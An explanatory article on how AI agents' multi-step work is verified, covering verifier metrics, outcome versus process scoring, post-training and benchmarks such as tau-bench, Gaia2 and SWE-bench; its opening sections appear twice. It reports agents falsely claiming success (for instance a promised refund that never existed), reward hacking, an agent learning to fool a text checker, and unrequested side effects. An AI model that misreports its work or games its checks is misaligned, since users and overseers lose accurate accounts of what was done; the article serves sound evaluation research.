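# Verifying what AI agents produce: why it is hard, and what post-training and fine-tuning add

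## What does it mean to verify an agent's work?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading the results. Verifying its work means deciding whether it did the task correctly. Developers verify work to measure how good an agent is, to pick the best of several attempts and to train the next version. A person can check a run by reading through it, but some runs take hundreds of steps, so developers hand much of the checking to programs and other models, which also make mistakes.

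### A worked example

Suppose a user wants the best men's face wash, going by the rankings in GQ or Men's Health, and asks an agent to buy it on Amazon. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, use this errand to illustrate how they check agents that operate a browser. The agent has to open a magazine's list, read off the winner, search for it on Amazon and head for the checkout. Written out, such a run is a sequence

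τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

in which each s is a screenshot and each a is an action: a click, a scroll, some typing. The number of steps T is a handful for filling in a form and can reach hundreds for a longer job. This recorded sequence, together with whatever reasoning the agent wrote down along the way, is the *trajectory*. Engineers also call it a transcript or a trace.

The *outcome* of a run is its final answer and the state in which it leaves files, databases or accounts. For the face wash, that means the agent's closing message and the resulting state of the user's Amazon account. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may close with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen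 and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trajectory can lack evidence about the final state, in which case a checker that reads only the trajectory has to rely on what the agent happened to record.

A *verifier* is anything that takes a task and a run and returns a verdict on whether the run was correct. Rosset and colleagues write it as a function, V(g, τ), where g is the goal in the user's words and τ is the run. The simplest verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but it can also be a score between 0 and 1 or a report that locates each mistake. The notation is slightly too narrow, because many verifiers also check the outcome by opening the files or querying the database. A verifier can also judge a run that is still in progress.

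Even g needs interpreting. The user said to buy the face wash, but the *rubric* for this errand (a list of separately scored criteria derived from the task) requires the agent to stop just before the final transaction. That is sensible if the user has not authorised a payment. If "buy it" counts as authorisation, an agent that stops there fails under the scoring rules of Rosset and colleagues. Someone has to decide whether it does before any verifier can mark the run.

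### Outcome and process

We might ask two questions about the errand. The *outcome question* is whether the user's goal was met or, as Rosset and colleagues put it, whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The *process question* is whether the agent acted well, given what it encountered along the way.

Judgments of an agent's process and its outcome usually agree. An agent that buys the wrong product, for example, fails on both. They differ when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. If a face wash is out of stock and the agent finds the right page, reports the problem clearly and stops, the process earns full marks, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no face wash. The same is true when a login wall or a broken website stops the agent. An agent that adds an extra item to the basket fails on outcome but loses only part of its process score, depending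 on how serious the addition is. If the agent gets around a blocked site and delivers the correct result from another source, Rosset and colleagues count the outcome as a success, though a user who cared which shop the agent used might disagree.

The outcome verdict is a yes or a no. For process, Rosset and colleagues add up the points the agent earned on the rubric and divide by the points available:

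process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ maximum points on applicable criteria

In one of their tasks, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi. It got 2 out of 2 points for running the search, 7 out of 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 1 out of 4 for reporting the price. Its total score was 10/13, or about 0.77. Only applicable criteria count, so if there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would have been dropped from both the points earned and the points available, and the agent would have scored 9/9.

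If the concern is correctness, the outcome question comes first. Checking the process is still useful, partly because outcomes can be slow or expensive to establish. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which deals with AI systems for scientific discovery, gives the example of results that need confirmation in a wet lab, and argues that process scores provide finer-grained evidence about things like tool use. But people agree less about process. When Rosset and colleagues had two annotators independently mark each of 103 web runs, the pairs agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time and on the process 72.8% of the time. I don't find the outcome figure reassuring either, because on about one run in five, two people who had practised on the same examples disagreed about whether the task was done.

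## What does it mean to verify an agent's work?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading the results. Verifying its work means deciding whether it did the task correctly. Developers need to know this to measure how good an agent is, pick the best of several attempts, and train the next version. A person can check by reading through the agent's steps, but some runs have hundreds of them, so developers leave much of the checking to programs and other models, which also make mistakes.

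### A worked example

Suppose a user wants the best men's face wash, going by GQ or Men's Health, and asks an agent to buy it on Amazon. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, use this errand to illustrate how they check agents that operate a browser. The agent has to find a magazine's recommendation, search for the product on Amazon and head for the checkout. Written out, such a run is a sequence

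τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

in which each s is a screenshot and each a is an action: a click, a scroll, some typing. The number of steps T is a handful for filling in a form and can reach hundreds for a longer job. This recorded sequence, together with whatever reasoning the agent wrote down along the way, is the *trajectory*. Engineers also call it a transcript or a trace.

The *outcome* is the final answer and the state in which the run leaves files, databases or accounts. For the face wash, that means the agent's closing message and the resulting state of the user's Amazon account. In an example from Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may close with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that a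 trajectory can lack evidence about the final state, so a checker that reads only the trajectory has to rely on what the agent happened to record.

A *verifier* is anything that takes a task and a run and returns a verdict on whether the run was correct. Rosset and colleagues write it as a function, V(g, τ), where g is the goal in the user's words and τ is the run. The simplest verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but it can also be a score between 0 and 1, or a longer report that locates each mistake. Some verifiers also open the files or query the database, which makes the outcome an additional input that the notation leaves out. A verifier can also judge a run that is still in progress.

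Even g needs interpreting. The user said to buy the face wash, yet the *rubric* for this task (a list of separately scored criteria derived from the task) requires the agent to reach the final transaction but not complete it. That is sensible if the user has not authorised a payment. If "buy it" counts as authorisation, stopping there is a failure, and the scoring rules of Rosset and colleagues treat it as one. Someone has to decide whether "buy it" authorises payment before any verifier can score the run.

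### Outcome and process

The *outcome question* is whether the agent met the user's goal or, as Rosset and colleagues put it, whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The *process question* is whether the agent acted well, given what it encountered along the way.

Outcome and process scores usually agree. An agent that buys the wrong product fails on both. The scores can differ when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. Suppose the face wash is out of stock, and the agent finds the right page, reports the problem clearly and stops. The outcome is a failure because the user has no face wash, but the process gets full marks. A login wall or a broken website has the same effect. An agent that adds an extra item to the basket fails on outcome but loses only part of its process score. If the agent gets round a blocked site and delivers the correct result from another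 source, Rosset and colleagues count the outcome as a success, though a user who cared which shop was used might disagree.

The outcome verdict is a yes or a no. For process, they add up the points the agent earned on the rubric and divide by the points available:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ maximum points on applicable criteria

One of their tasks asks for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent got 2 out of 2 points for running the search, 7 out of 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 1 out of 4 for reporting the price, for a score of 10/13, or about 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would not have been applicable. It would have been left out of both the points earned and the points possible, and the same work would have scored 9/9.

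If the concern is correctness, the first question is whether the agent achieved the right outcome. Checking the process is still useful, partly because outcomes can be slow or expensive to establish. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which deals with AI systems for discovery, gives the example of results that need confirmation in a wet lab, where process scores can supply finer-grained evidence. But people agree less about process than about outcome. When Rosset and colleagues compared pairs of annotators on 103 web tasks, the pairs agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time and on the process 72.8%. Even for outcomes, two people who had trained on the same practice examples disagreed about whether the agent had done the task on about one run in five, so the human labels that researchers use to test verifiers also contain errors.

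### Counting a verifier's mistakes

In an example with invented numbers, an agent makes 100 runs, careful people determine which were correct, and a verifier then gives its own verdict on each.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Failed runs | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The 12 failed runs that the verifier passed are false positives. The *false positive rate* is their share of all failed runs, 12/60 or 20%. The 10 correct runs that the verifier rejected are false negatives, and the *false negative rate* is their share of all correct runs, 10/40 or 25%. *Precision* is the share of passed runs that were correct, 30/42 or about 71%.

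Precision depends on the agent as well as the verifier. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checks a weaker agent that succeeds in only 100 runs out of 1,000, it passes 75 of the correct runs and 180 of the failed ones. Precision drops to 29%, so most of the runs it passes are now failures.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 78% in the table. That sounds decent until one notices that a "verifier" which rejected everything would get 60%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall pass rate:

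κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.42 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.60 = 0.516, so κ = (0.78 − 0.516)/(1 − 0.516), or about 0.55. The verifier that rejects everything gets 0, and one that agrees perfectly would get 1. For comparison, the pairs of human annotators above reached 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process.

Many verifiers return a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a run passes. A stricter cut-off means fewer false positives and more false negatives. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the score without fixing a cut-off. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct run, counting ties as half. A coin flip would get 0.5. The table allows 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one failed and one correct run. The bare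 pass/reject verdicts put 1,440 of them in the right order and 120 in the wrong order, and tie on the other 840, so the AUROC is 1,860/2,400, or 0.775. AUROC does not depend on how many runs failed, so it does not reflect the collapse in precision with a weaker agent.

It is useful to report a checker's false positive and false negative rates separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a large change in the kind of mistake it makes. Rosset and colleagues replaced the model inside WebVoyager's checker for web agents with a newer one. On 140 runs, accuracy rose only from 0.67 to 0.70, but the false positive rate (the share of failed runs the checker accepted) fell from 0.45 to 0.10, and the false negative rate (the share of successful runs it rejected) rose from 0.24 to 0.44.

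### Where the judgment comes from

A person can check the face-wash errand by looking at the screenshots and the account. Anthropic considers human grading the gold standard for quality, but also slow and expensive.

A fixed rule or test can also check an agent's work. If the agent was asked to place an order, a short script could look in the order database for the right product and quantity. If it was asked to write code, the check could run the project's tests. These checks are fast, repeatable and inexpensive to run, but they tend to reject valid solutions that their writers did not foresee.

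The remaining verifiers are models. A *judge* is a general language model instructed to assess the run, with no special training for doing so. It can handle open-ended tasks, but its verdicts can vary from one call to the next, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders. A *trained verifier* is a model that developers have fine-tuned to give verdicts or scores. It is an *outcome reward model* if it gives one score to the whole run and a *process reward model* if it scores each step. *E-valuator* (2025) also distinguishes judges, which write out a score after each step, from process reward models, which developers fine-tune to predict whether each step is correct. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) notes that training a verifier requires costly labels and that the resulting verifier may not carry over to a new domain.

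Finally, the model that did the work can also check it, which is called *self-checking*. This is convenient, but whatever misled the model the first time may mislead it again.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, sort roughly 150 verifiers for robots in much the same way and find a trade-off. The closer the source of judgment is to the model being tested, the less time and fewer resources a verdict takes, but the harder it is to show that a high score means success. This pattern comes from a review of the literature, not an experiment. Software agents can be easier to check than robots because a checker can query a database to see whether it contains an order, whereas a robot has to infer from camera images whether a cup is on a shelf. This advantage disappears when the agent works on someone else's live website, because the checker cannot query that site's database.

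### Post-training

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. *Post-training* is all the training that comes after. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training techniques as a growing source of improvements in AI capabilities. Two forms of post-training matter here.

*Supervised fine-tuning* is learning from examples. Developers collect prompts x with good responses y and adjust the model so that those responses become more probable. In the notation of *Select and Improve* (2026), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, training maximises

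Σ log π(y | x), summed over the example pairs.

An agent might be trained this way on successful runs by a stronger agent, and a verifier on runs labeled with the correct verdicts.

*Reinforcement learning* needs prompts but no model answers. The model produces its own responses, a checker R marks each one 1 or 0, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average mark:

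Σ E[R(x, y)], summed over the prompts, with y drawn from the model itself.

R is a verifier. When it is a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes this from the best-known form of preference tuning, in which a model that has learned human preferences gives the scores.

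The formula depends on the task only through R. If R gives a 1 to a botched run, training makes botched runs of that kind more common. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score from the checker without doing the task as intended. Reward and real performance can diverge for a long time before anybody notices. Verma, writing about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

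### Three uses, three costs of error

How much a verifier's mistake matters depends on how its verdict is used. Sun and colleagues list three uses: rewarding an agent during training, guiding it while it works, and evaluating it after deployment. Guidance can mean choosing among the agent's attempts.

When a verifier is used for grading, some of its errors cancel out. The verifier in the table reports that the agent succeeded 42% of the time, close to the true 40%, although 22 of its verdicts are wrong. This close match was luck. With the same error rates, an agent that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 25.5% of the time, and one that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 69.5% of the time. A fallible verifier overstates the success rates of weak agents and understates those of strong ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it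 is.

Choosing usually means *best-of-n selection*, in which one runs the agent n times on a task and keeps the run that the verifier ranks highest. Only the ranking within each task counts, and often it can't affect the result because the runs all pass or all fail. Sun and colleagues worked with five runs on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of technical jobs on the command line. On 50 tasks all five runs passed the benchmark's own tests, and on 3 tasks none did, so the verifier could make a difference only on the other 36. *Oracle selection*, meaning best-of-n with a perfect verifier, would therefore solve 86 of the 89 tasks, the most any verifier could achieve on those runs.

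Verifier errors do the most harm when the verifier is used for training. In the table, 12 of the 42 runs that would earn a reward are failures, and the agent learns from those as readily as from the other 30. Wan and colleagues describe a worse problem. Occasional errors average out when a verifier ranks runs that an agent produced without regard to the score. But an agent in training is in effect searching for whatever scores well, so one kind of failure that the verifier wrongly passes can spoil the reward, even if it hardly ever occurred when researchers first measured the verifier's error rate.

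## Why is a multi-step run harder to check than a single answer?

A checker can mark the answer to a sum by comparing it with a key. For most agent tasks, nobody can write such a key in advance. Several quite different runs may all be correct, and the evidence that a run failed may be in a database the checker never opens, or on a screen that appeared for one step out of a hundred.

### Many routes to one goal

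*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents on questions that take several lookups. One question is how many points drivers older than 28 scored in total at the Formula 1 race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. An agent could identify the race through a search engine or Wikipedia, then look up the results and the drivers' ages with various tools. A checker that compared each run with one recorded solution would reject correct runs that took a different path.

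Gritta and colleagues instead wrote a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, which mostly allow any of several tools for a step. Writing even this looser list meant deciding which routes are acceptable. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, found the right total but scored 84 out of 100 because it added up the points without running code. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini followed the list more closely and scored 97, but it got the answer wrong because of a reasoning error about the drivers.

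Gritta and colleagues argue that the missing calculation matters in fields like medicine and law, because an agent that skips a required step may have been right by luck. In *VeriCUA*, by contrast, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) instruct their verifier, which checks agents that operate computers and phones, to ignore the steps the agent took if the end state is right. If the only question is whether the agent did this task correctly, ignoring the steps seems better to me than marking down a correct sum. But this works only if the checker can establish the end state and the task makes clear which end state is right.

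### Tasks that leave success open

Users rarely specify a task as precisely as an examiner would. Rosset and colleagues describe a user who asks where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place. The conference has a secondary venue in Mexico City, and it is unclear whether an answer that omits it is correct. Another user asks for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy, and the agent books one through OpenTable.

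Rosset and colleagues settle such cases by "primary intent". They assume that the user mainly wants a table and will be flexible about the website unless the user says otherwise. They also don't penalize an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6. These conventions are sensible, but a user with credit to spend on Resy would reject the OpenTable booking, and the checker would have no way to know this from the run.

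An agent can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by asking the user. Under the same rules, an agent that asks for missing information passes, and one that guesses fails if the guess does not match what the user meant. Two identical runs can therefore deserve different verdicts if their users had different preferences and neither wrote them down.

### Side effects and obstacles

A wrong answer to a sum has no side effects, but an agent can do what the user asked and also take actions the user didn't request. In one run that Rosset and colleagues examined, the task was to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. They treat an unrequested warranty in the basket the same way. In that case, the user has to notice the extra charge and undo it.

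Side effects are hard to check for because the request lists only what should change, not everything that should stay the same. A rubric written from the task will usually miss them. Sun, Yu and colleagues describe a phone agent that recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. A verifier that only checked whether a new video existed would pass this run, and two other automatic verifiers did pass it. To catch the mistake, a verifier has to count the new files, which requires knowing what was on the phone before the agent started.

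An agent can also behave well and still fail because of an obstacle, such as a login wall it has no password for or the out-of-stock face wash. The checker then has to decide whether the obstacle was real and whether the agent could have got past it. Rosset and colleagues excuse an agent when the product is sold out, but penalise one that gives up after one failed attempt or ignores a filter that would have found the item.

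That judgment can depend on pages the agent never opened. Suppose an agent reports that a business offers no online booking. Rosset and colleagues accept this if none of the pages show a booking system and there is no general reason to think one exists. They reject the answer of an agent that was asked for the top hockey team in the Western Conference but looked only at the Central Division. Even if every screenshot in that run were consistent with the answer, the checker would need to know that the conference also has a Pacific Division.

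### Evidence that is easy to miss, or missing

Neither an agent's closing message nor the screen reliably shows whether a task was done. A document may display edits that the agent never saved to disk. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Their verifier reached a decision on 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and app databases. In each condition, it wrongly passed 3 of the 41 failed runs. Hidden state can also make a correct run look like a failure. In one run, the agent queued media files in the right order, but only the app's playback database showed this, and two other verifiers rejected the run.

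Sometimes the decisive evidence appears only briefly in the recording of a run. One phone agent chose a park and gave a well-written answer, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. Two of the three judges that Sun, Yu and colleagues compared with their own verifier passed the run. A checker that looks only at the last few screenshots cannot catch this error.

Giving a checker everything creates another problem, because the relevant detail may be tiny. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. The abstract on its screen gave an improvement of 2.8% on a standard score, but the agent reported 6.2%. To catch that error, a checker has to compare one number in the answer with one number on one page. The records can also be enormous. On the Formula 1 question, GPT-4.1 accumulated over 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of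 words) and GPT-4.1-mini about 750,000.

In other runs, nobody recorded the evidence. Sun, Yu and colleagues had their verifier examine 715 recordings from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, without access to the websites. For 23% of them, the verifier's search for evidence was inconclusive, so it fell back on its first impression. The verifier's strict rules of evidence may explain part of that 23%, but what the recording contains clearly matters too. In a separate comparison on WebArena, the verifier could decide 33% of runs from screenshots alone and 75% when the recording also included a text description of each page's elements. Accuracy, including the fallback verdicts, was 80% in both cases.

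### Silent failures

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes silent failures, in which an agent quits partway through a task but still writes a fluent reply. Unlike a program crash, these failures trigger no error message.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted a closely related failure, in which the agent says it has completed the task but the database shows it has not. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when no refund exists. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and 1,730 of those runs failed. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs, 47% of the failed retail runs and 3% of the failed telecom runs.

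Advani attributes the gap to the simulated telecom customer being able to check the state of the system independently, so that a false claim is soon caught. That is plausible, but the telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, and Advani says that establishing the cause would take more environments of this kind. The labels come from matching phrases in the closing message, and human readers agreed with them on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

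On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not need to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had such an entry. This figure covers older models and only the two agent designs that ever report failure, so it should not be read as a general rate.

Some silent failures start outside the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes an agent that asks a catalogue service how many samples meet two conditions. The service returns a plausible but wrong count and no error. The agent's own steps are all reasonable, so a checker that reads only the record finds nothing wrong. In tests built around such faults, unprotected agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Warnings helped little unless the prompt also allowed the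 agent to answer that the count "cannot be determined". Allowing that answer cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports on eight weeks of failures in one deployed agent system. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, but they stopped 87% of them from happening again. The most effective way to detect failures was to have a person read the output.

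### The arithmetic of length

Even without any of these complications, length alone would make runs harder to get right and harder to check. Suppose a task takes N steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, *independently* of how the other steps went. Then

P(no error in N steps) = pᴺ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a 100-step run is free of error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance is about 90% over 10 steps and less than 1% over 500. For 90% of 100-step runs to be free of error, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

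A checker that examines every step has the same problem. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1% of correct steps, again independently, and rejects any run in which it raises an alarm. It will reject 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of flawless 100-step runs (false negatives, in the terms used earlier). A checker with the same false-alarm rate that marks a single answer would reject only 1% of correct answers. To keep false rejections of 100-step runs down to 5%, the step checker would have to raise false alarms on only about one correct step in 2,000.

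Real step scores are not independent, and if false alarms cluster in the same few runs, fewer flawless runs will have one. The problem still occurs in practice. *E-valuator* tested a judge that scored an agent after each tool call on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The judge flagged 60% of correct runs, even though its cut-off was meant to limit false alarms to 40%. *E-valuator* proposes a method that combines the scores so far into one measure of suspicion, and sets the cut-off using the highest value this measure reaches in each of a sample of correct runs. With this method, false alarms fell to 31% of correct runs, while the share of failed runs caught fell from 84% to 78%.

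The independence assumption is also doubtful for the agent. If the agent never errs on the easier half of tasks and gets each step wrong 2% of the time on the other half, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but 57% of 100-step runs are free of error instead of 37%.

This makes it hard to tell from success rates how errors build up within a run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of task length, where length is the time a person would need. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so 50% would become 25%. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing success rates across tasks cannot show this. In the example with easy and hard tasks, most runs still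 free of error after 100 steps are easy ones, so the observed error rate falls from 1% to about 0.2% per step even though the agent has not become more reliable on any task.

#### When errors can be repaired

More basically, the 37% is the chance of making no errors, not the chance of success. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and carry on. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%) in web tasks.

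*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers a simple model of this. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q, and a run with an error recovers with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. With q = 0.01, to match the example above, and b = 0.05, 37% of 100-step runs end clean if the agent never recovers, as before. That rises to about 69% if r is 0.1 and about 90% if r is 0.5. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in all three cases.

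How often agents recover from errors is less clear. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports much worse results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On two benchmarks of long tool-using tasks, 79% and 96% of the model's runs contained an error, and the model later repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps. This recovery rate is not directly comparable with the one in *When to Intervene?*, because the agents and tasks differ and *ReflectPO* used a language model to identify the errors.

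Agents can recover from errors, which helps the user but makes checking harder. A checker can't fail a run at the first error, because it has to keep reading to see whether the agent repaired the damage. In the desktop tasks, recovery took a median of two steps but as many as 78.

### People find it hard too

The pairs of annotators mentioned earlier labelled runs for CUAVerifierBench, which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase released in April 2026. It includes 106 web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, each labelled by at least two outside annotators. The annotators first judged each run on their own. They then saw the verdict and scores of the Universal Verifier, an automatic checker that the same researchers built, and said whether they agreed.

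Kappa on outcome was 0.57 in the first stage, the figure given earlier, and 0.53 in the second. On process it ranged from 0.36 to 0.45, depending on the stage and on whether it was calculated from the annotators' yes-or-no verdicts or from their rubric scores converted to pass or fail.

After seeing the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments. Of the 34 they changed, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator described three runs that suggest why. In the first, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, so the annotator was inclined to trust the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. In the second, the agent found the names of the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps the user wanted but never reported them. In the third, the services the agent listed at UPS locations sounded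 normal but appeared in none of the screenshots, and the annotator had filled the gap from background knowledge.

Anyone can confirm these mistakes by going back to the run, so the verifier was evidently useful. In some of the other flips, annotators may have deferred to the verifier. Every annotator saw its actual verdict, and no comparison group took a second look without a verdict or with a deliberately wrong one. The second-stage labels are also no longer independent of the verifier, so they are a lenient test of it.

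Kappa fell when the annotators had more information, even though raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%. The annotators were now failing many more runs, and two people who both fail most runs will often agree by chance, which kappa discounts. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement rose from about 0.53 to 0.63, enough to lower kappa despite the higher raw agreement.

Although 34 judgments changed, the number of runs in dispute fell only from 21 to 18. Many of the changes must therefore have created new disagreements or come in pairs, with both annotators of a run changing their minds. If both were right to change, they had earlier agreed on the wrong answer.

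### What can "correct" mean when careful people disagree?

People can disagree about a run because someone missed something or because they read the question differently. In the Porsche run, the task has a right answer that somebody overlooked, which more time, a second reader or a good automatic checker can fix. In the NeurIPS case, two people can know all the same facts and still disagree about what the question means, so more evidence about the run won't help. Someone has to choose a reading, ideally before the agent starts, and the verdict is then correct relative to that choice.

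High agreement among annotators does not show that the choice was a good one. AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of 1,302 web runs with expert labels, reports that its annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 of the runs labelled as successes, and the expert rejected 8. In one of these, the agent had to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile phone screenshot. That label looks like a mistake, but the expert may have rejected other runs by applying stricter guidelines, and the review rests on one person's judgment of a small sample.

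Some developers use a separate verifier for each criterion. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes how Microsoft trains its browser agents using one verifier each for correctness, efficiency, and whether the agent stopped to consult the user when it should have. A run enters the training data only if it passes all three. This makes it clearer what each verdict covers, though judging correctness still requires deciding what the user meant.

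Disagreement between annotators also limits how well a test can measure a verifier's accuracy. A verifier that copied one CUAVerifierBench annotator perfectly would reach a kappa of only 0.57 against the other. A majority vote, with a third person to break ties, removes some individual mistakes but does not catch a failure that both annotators missed.

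## What can tests, state checks and proofs establish?

When two annotators disagree about a run, a program can sometimes settle the question. It can compare the agent's final database with the one a correct run would leave, run tests on the agent's code, or check a formal proof step by step. These programs check the outcome directly, so a confident closing message doesn't affect the result. But someone first has to write the target database, the tests or the formal statement, and a mistake there affects every result.

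### Comparing the final state

tau-bench, the forerunner of the customer-service benchmark in Advani's study, checks an agent by its effect on a database. Each task comes with a list of actions that solve it. Carrying out those actions on a fresh copy of the database produces the target. The agent works on another copy, and at the end the checker compares the two. The airline agent that promised a $686 refund and never issued it would fail, because the target contains a refund and the agent's copy does not.

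Comparing whole databases also catches many side effects that a rubric misses, since any extra order or altered record makes the copies differ. It can't detect errors that the database doesn't record, such as wrong advice to the customer. It also treats two runs alike if they end in the same state. *ARE* (2025), which describes a Meta platform for building simulated environments, gives the example of an agent that adds an event in the wrong place and then corrects it, ending in the same state as if it had been right the first time.

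### Matching the agent's actions

The verifier in ARE compares actions instead of end states. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mark 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone. In one, the user asks the agent to message each colleague the user is meeting that day to ask who will order the cab, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

A human annotator first records the shortest list of *write* actions that solves the task, meaning actions that change something. With three colleagues, that is essentially three messages and a cab order. Read actions, such as opening the calendar, don't count, so the agent can look things up however it likes. The verifier then works through these steps:

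1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. If the agent sent four messages and the annotator's list has three, the run fails at once.
2. For each action on the list, it looks for an unmatched agent action that used the same tool with equivalent arguments. Identifiers must match exactly. For free text, such as the wording of a message, a language model judges whether the two versions are equivalent.
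3. It checks the order of actions that depend on each other. The cab order has to come after the messages, but the messages can go out in any order.
4. It checks the timing of any action that the list delays by more than a second. The agent may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, so the cab order must come between 2:55 and 3:25 after the action it depends on.
5. It passes the run only if every action on the list has a match.

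If the scenario has several turns of conversation, the verifier repeats this after each turn. Froger and colleagues tested it on 450 hand-labelled runs. In the table, recall is the share of correct runs that the verifier passes.

| Verifier | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE verifier with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ARE verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
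| ARE verifier with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Judge alone, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The judge in the last row received the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt. The published figures imply that about 31% of the runs were correct, that this judge passed about a third of the failed runs, and that the ARE verifier with the same Llama model passed fewer than 1% of the failed runs. The ARE verifier probably benefits from using the model only for narrow questions, such as whether two emails are equivalent, and ordinary code to check counts, order and timing.

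The labels record the verdict the verifier should have given, so the 0.98 shows that it applies Gaia2's rules reliably, but not that the rules match what users want. They treat only one set of write actions as correct for each task, so an agent that uses the Messages app where the annotator used Chats will fail. An agent that repairs its own mistake can also fail, because the repair adds a write action. *ARE* presents this strictness as useful for safety, and it makes sense for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, but a user may not mind an extra calendar edit if the calendar ends up correct.

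The verifier also needs an annotated solution for every task, so it can be used on benchmarks that include them but not on new requests from users. The text check still relies on a language model, and in training experiments an agent learned to fool an early version of the check.

### Running tests on code

Tests leave the agent more freedom, because they check how the finished code behaves, not which actions produced it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its problems from bug reports and feature requests that developers have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the request and the code from before the fix. The checker applies the agent's changes, called a *patch*, and runs two sets of tests hidden from the agent. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second already passes on the old code and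 should still pass, which guards against breaking something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The project's developers usually wrote these tests to check one particular fix, their own. That makes the tests prone to errors in both directions.

#### Correct code that fails

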